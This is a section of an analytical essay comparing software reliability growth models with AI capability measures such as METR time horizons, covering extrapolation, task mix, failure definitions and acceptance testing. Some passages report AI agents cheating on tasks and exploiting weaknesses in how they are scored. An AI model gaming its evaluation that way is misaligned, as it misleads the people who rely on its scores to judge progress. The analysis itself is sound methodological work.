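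## Which lessons carry over to AI capability models

The dispute over METR's chart resembles the older dispute over growth models, but few authors have asked how far the resemblance goes. Zhao and Pan and colleagues both apply software reliability to AI, but they treat reliability as separate from capability. Zhao holds that benchmark scores and reliability claims are answers to different questions, and Pan and colleagues warn against mistaking growth in capability for growth in reliability. Neither work examines whether capability scores and time horizons share the weaknesses of growth models, so the comparison must be inferred from the record of each kind of model. Most of the problems with growth models recur in some form in AI capability models, but AI evaluators also have kinds of evidence that software engineers lacked.

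### Extrapolation beyond the data

Growth models forecast badly over long periods because curves that agreed about the past, like Miller's two, disagreed about the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, found the same ambiguity in METR's data. They took the horizons of 15 models that led the field when released, the latest from November 2025, and replaced METR's exponential with an S-shaped curve:

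horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The fitted curve began to slow on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. However, Ge and colleagues caution that the two fits minimised different kinds of error. They concluded that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

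The S-curve from Ge and colleagues soon failed. Its growth began to slow around June 2025, when new models had horizons of about 100 minutes. A curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it begins to slow, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 was released three months later and tested on the larger suite, and even its lower confidence limit was above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, and its quick failure supports them.

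Even someone who accepts exponential growth has to choose which years to fit. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on the new suite and published three doubling times. If T is the doubling time in days, the horizon a year later is

320 · 2^(365/T) minutes

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |
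| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |

The fits cover different periods, so they don't all estimate the same rate. If progress sped up in 2024, the first row may be the best guide, but a short period can include a lucky run of releases. The fits also predate the correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Taking the full 20 per cent off the starting value gives 74, 30 and 15 hours. The correction would probably lengthen the doubling times too, since it mainly affected recent models.

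The suite that produced these forecasts could not have been used to tell which was right, because all three exceed 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. Scoring a series of shorter forecasts would help, as it did for growth models, but METR's new trend was based on only 11 leading models. With 11 predictions, a u-plot distance would have to exceed about 0.39 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and there would be very few errors from which to estimate a recalibration.

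A horizon forecast also extrapolates to longer tasks than those tested. METR's tasks took people up to about 30 hours, but the forecast horizon is 93 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time. If difficulty levelled off over some range, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons would rise sharply with little change in ability. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would stall while ability kept improving.

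Software reliability growth models explain why reliability improves: testing exposes faults and programmers remove them. METR's trend has no such mechanism. It relates time horizons to release dates, which stand in for the money, computing power and research that produce better systems. A change in any of these could alter the trend in ways that earlier data points would not predict. The precedent therefore supports forecasts of a few months, checked against each new release, more than forecasts of several years.

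### Dependence on the mix of tasks

A program's failure intensity depended on its operational profile. METR's time horizon estimates similarly changed when it revised its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

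METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also changed its testing software and re-tested fewer models, so the comparison is imperfect. The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs.

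Item response theory can, in principle, correct for the mix of tasks. Growth models had no such correction, because a fault that causes many failures for one user may cause none for another.

The correction works only if there is a single ability. Ho and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, and they acknowledge that one number can't cleanly capture what AI models can do. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which places more than 750 models on one capability scale, leaves open how many abilities there are. Different benchmarks cover different models, so the data are too sparse to show whether the remaining errors follow a pattern. The paper's scores rank models much as Epoch's index does, with a correlation of 0.93, but the paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass such a check.

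*One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a single index with several factors, partly by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores. It reports that structural and predictive tests disagree about economic benchmarks. Similarly, reliability growth modellers could rank the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models by their forecasts, even though no test on a single record could show which model was true.

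If there are several abilities, the overall score depends on how much weight the evaluator's choice of tasks gives each one, much as the parcel program's failure rate depended on each shop's orders. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 at coding and 0 at reading images, while model B has 1 at both. If a suite gives coding 80 per cent of the weight and images 20 per cent, A leads by 1.6 to 1. If the weights are swapped, B leads by 1 to 0.4.

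Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a valid time horizon, the first being that the tasks represent real work. They assume this condition holds and test others. They also cite earlier work in which the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly, by METR on tasks that involved understanding videos and by Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So probably no constant factor could convert a horizon for software tasks into one for other kinds of work.

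### Dependence on the definition of failure

A failure count depended on how assessors defined failure and on the oracle that applied the definition. For time horizons, such choices can matter more than uncertainty about the trend. For June 2026, seven months after the release of Opus 4.5, METR's three doubling times implied horizons of 28, 16 and 11 hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate that counts cheating as failure matches the slowest trend, and the other two exceed the fastest. Nobody could use this result to choose between the trends without first deciding how to treat cheating.

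An AI agent can also look for weaknesses in how it is scored, a problem that growth modellers did not have. A parcel program could benefit from a careless clerk only by accident. Pan and colleagues warn that a higher task score may come from exploiting the evaluator. An oracle's errors already mattered more as conventional software improved, but as AI improves they may also become more common, which would make progress look faster than it is.

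### Weak evidence at extreme success rates

Failure-free testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate without an enormous number of tests. Capability models have a related weakness, because tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails reveal little about its ability. If the difficulties are known, the standard error of an estimated ability is approximately

1 / √(Σ a² · P(1 − P))

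where a is a task's slope, P is the model's probability of success on it, and the sum runs over independent tasks. With a slope of 1 and 100 tasks that the model passes half the time, the standard error is 0.2. If it passes each of them 99 per cent of the time, the standard error is 1.0.

Scoring errors also distort ability estimates more when scores are close to 100 per cent. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct solutions, a model that solves 99 per cent of the tasks scores 94 per cent. With a slope of 1, its estimated ability drops by 1.8 units, more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

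Evaluators can set harder tasks, a remedy that reliability engineers did not have. Replacing the bookshop's orders with more difficult ones would no longer measure the bookshop's failure rate, but a capability scale can join easy tests to hard ones. *The Price of Intelligence* provides some evidence that this works. Scores were most precise for the best models, although the paper had predicted they would be least precise because those models have nearly mastered some benchmarks. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, because laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks.

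METR has found the remedy harder to apply because long tasks are expensive. Miller thought growth models suited moderate levels of reliability, where testing could last at least ten times as long as the desired time between failures. By analogy, a task suite needs many tasks much longer than the horizon it measures. METR's suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more when the best models' horizons reached 12 hours.

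Harder tasks don't help establish high reliability. METR's original figures for Opus 4.5 imply a curve with a 99 per cent horizon of 6 seconds, while Ord's half-life formula gives 4 minutes from the same 50 per cent horizon. Both estimates depend on the shape of the curve in a range where few results constrain it. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at a given task length would take about 300 independent tasks of that length with no failures.

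A model with a longer 50 per cent time horizon isn't necessarily much more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability does not rise uniformly with capability. Even leading models were only modestly consistent when they repeated a task.

### Systems that change and training aimed at the tests

Growth models had to assume how each repair affected reliability, because every repair produced a program with almost no test record of its own. Capability models mostly avoid this problem. METR tests each AI model separately and assumes nothing about how its developer improved on the previous one, so its estimate for one model still holds if the next turns out worse.

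But an evaluation tests the agent software and settings along with the AI model. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran some models on the same tasks under both systems. With the new software, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of this could be chance, though o3's scores on individual tasks were significantly higher with the old software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, assessors in the British nuclear industry treat any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. By that standard, a time horizon would apply only to the particular combination of model, agent software and settings that was tested.

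Training aimed at the tests is a more serious problem. At Tandem, old tests lost their value because programmers had already removed the faults those tests could find. A benchmark similarly loses value if developers train on its tasks or on close copies. SWE-bench, a set of software problems taken from GitHub, may be an example. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical account of AI, argues that SWE-bench scores partly measured peculiarities of the test software and how developers had configured their training.

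Such training can still produce real improvement. A programmer who repairs a fault found by a test helps every user who would have encountered it, and a model trained on coding problems may get better at coding generally. To measure how much of the gain carries over to tasks unlike those in training, evaluators need tasks that developers have not seen.

If every developer trains for the same kind of test, scores may keep following the forecast trend whether or not the gains extend to other work. Accurate forecasts therefore would not show that the gains are general. One-step-ahead tests of reliability growth models had the same limitation for conventional software.

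### Where AI evaluators have better evidence

Growth modellers usually had one failure record for each program, so they had to assume a pattern of fault rates. AI evaluators can give the same tasks to many systems and estimate the difficulty of each task from the results. This partly solves the problem of choosing between models that fit a single record equally well. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, fitted their curves to about four fifths of METR's 79 task families, predicted the results on the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. Their curves did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

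Variation in difficulty limited the benefit of letting several programs vote, but it is useful in AI capability models because item response theory relies on it to place systems on a common scale.

Even with many systems, the scale's unit is still a convention. Many AI systems also share methods and training data, so the difficulties estimated from them may not hold for a system built differently.

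An AI evaluator can repeat a test by running the same model again, whereas Nagel and Skrivan had to debug each program fifty times. Repeated runs can distinguish a model that has an even chance of passing each task from one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Both succeed on 50 per cent of attempts. In five attempts at each task, the first model succeeds at least once on about 97 per cent of tasks and every time on about 3 per cent. For the second model, both figures are 50 per cent.

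Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks, however. In METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83 per cent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that independent attempts would have agreed only about 60 per cent of the time. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, n attempts carry as much information about the model's overall success rate as

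n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.6, for example, six attempts are worth 1.5.

A useful capability score is also easier to produce than a useful failure intensity, because it only has to compare systems. If one model is better than another on every kind of task, it will fail less often under any operational profile. An evaluator who wants only a ranking may not need to know the profile, and scoring errors that affect both models equally will often leave the ranking unchanged. But a buyer can't learn from the ranking how often the better model will fail.

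Time horizons restore an absolute unit, but they bring back the problems of choosing representative tasks and defining failure. For 29 per cent of the tasks, the human time came from an expert's estimate because METR lacked valid measurements. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons on METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even if the hours are doubtful.

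Capability models are harder to check than growth models. Engineers could eventually check a failure intensity by counting failures in service. A capability score of 2.65 implies success rates on particular benchmarks, and no observation of ordinary use could contradict it directly. It resembles the number of faults in the Jelinski-Moranda model, which helped to fit the curve but was never visible to users. A time horizon is easier to check, because researchers can compare the success rates it predicts with results on real tasks.

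### Acceptance testing as an alternative

Given these difficulties, evaluators might stop trying to measure capability and instead use acceptance testing, which checks whether a system meets a stated requirement in its intended use. Zhao comes close to this position, although he wants reliability claims to complement capability scores, not replace them. He compares fault-finding to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test. He considers challenging benchmarks closer to the lessons, because their designers choose tasks that expose weaknesses.

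Acceptance testing still requires statistical inference about a hidden quantity, the probability of failure. Musa's procedure for accepting or rejecting software needed an operational profile to select the tests, a definition of failure to score them and a probability model to decide when to stop. Zhao asks for the same three things for language models. Acceptance testing mainly avoids extrapolation, because it concerns one version of a system in one kind of use.

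Acceptance testing can also require many tasks. Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to take over tasks that each require eight hours of human work, and will accept a failure rate of at most 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets this limit, the firm needs to see it complete about 150 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that fails only 1 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of passing. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Success on all 31 would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate on such tasks was below about 9 per cent. Acceptance testing is therefore most practical for short, frequent tasks, such as billing questions, and least practical for the long tasks that time horizons were designed to track.

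The best argument for measuring capability is that many decisions must be made before anyone knows how a model will be used. A developer choosing safeguards for an unreleased model has no operational profile, and neither does a government preparing for next year's systems. Misuse is even harder to profile, because attackers choose inputs that defeat a system's defences, and Zhao accepts that their behaviour need not follow any profile of normal use. An acceptance test for one use also gives no basis for predicting success in others without a theory that connects them. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability and proposes linking test questions to the skills they require. It also warns that evaluators have borrowed assumptions from human testing that may not fit AI models.

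Supporters of acceptance testing can point out that researchers produced new growth models for decades without finding one that engineers could trust on an unfamiliar program. Statistical testing under a stated profile, by contrast, supported a modest claim about the protection software at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini thought a well-founded claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would be more useful than a claim of one in a billion with little evidence. An acceptance test can also show that the evidence is insufficient, while a capability model will usually produce a score from whatever data it receives.

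Acceptance testing is better suited to approving a particular use, because the decision depends on a failure rate, which neither a capability score nor a time horizon provides. But the operational profile is probably much less stable for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor's protection system. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2000 that office software often changes how people work. If people give an AI model harder tasks as it improves, its failure rate in use may hardly change. In the extreme case, users who always chose tasks at the model's 50 per cent horizon would see half of them fail, however capable the model became. Assessors would need to repeat the acceptance test as use changed, and they would need a measure of task difficulty to recognise that the model had improved.
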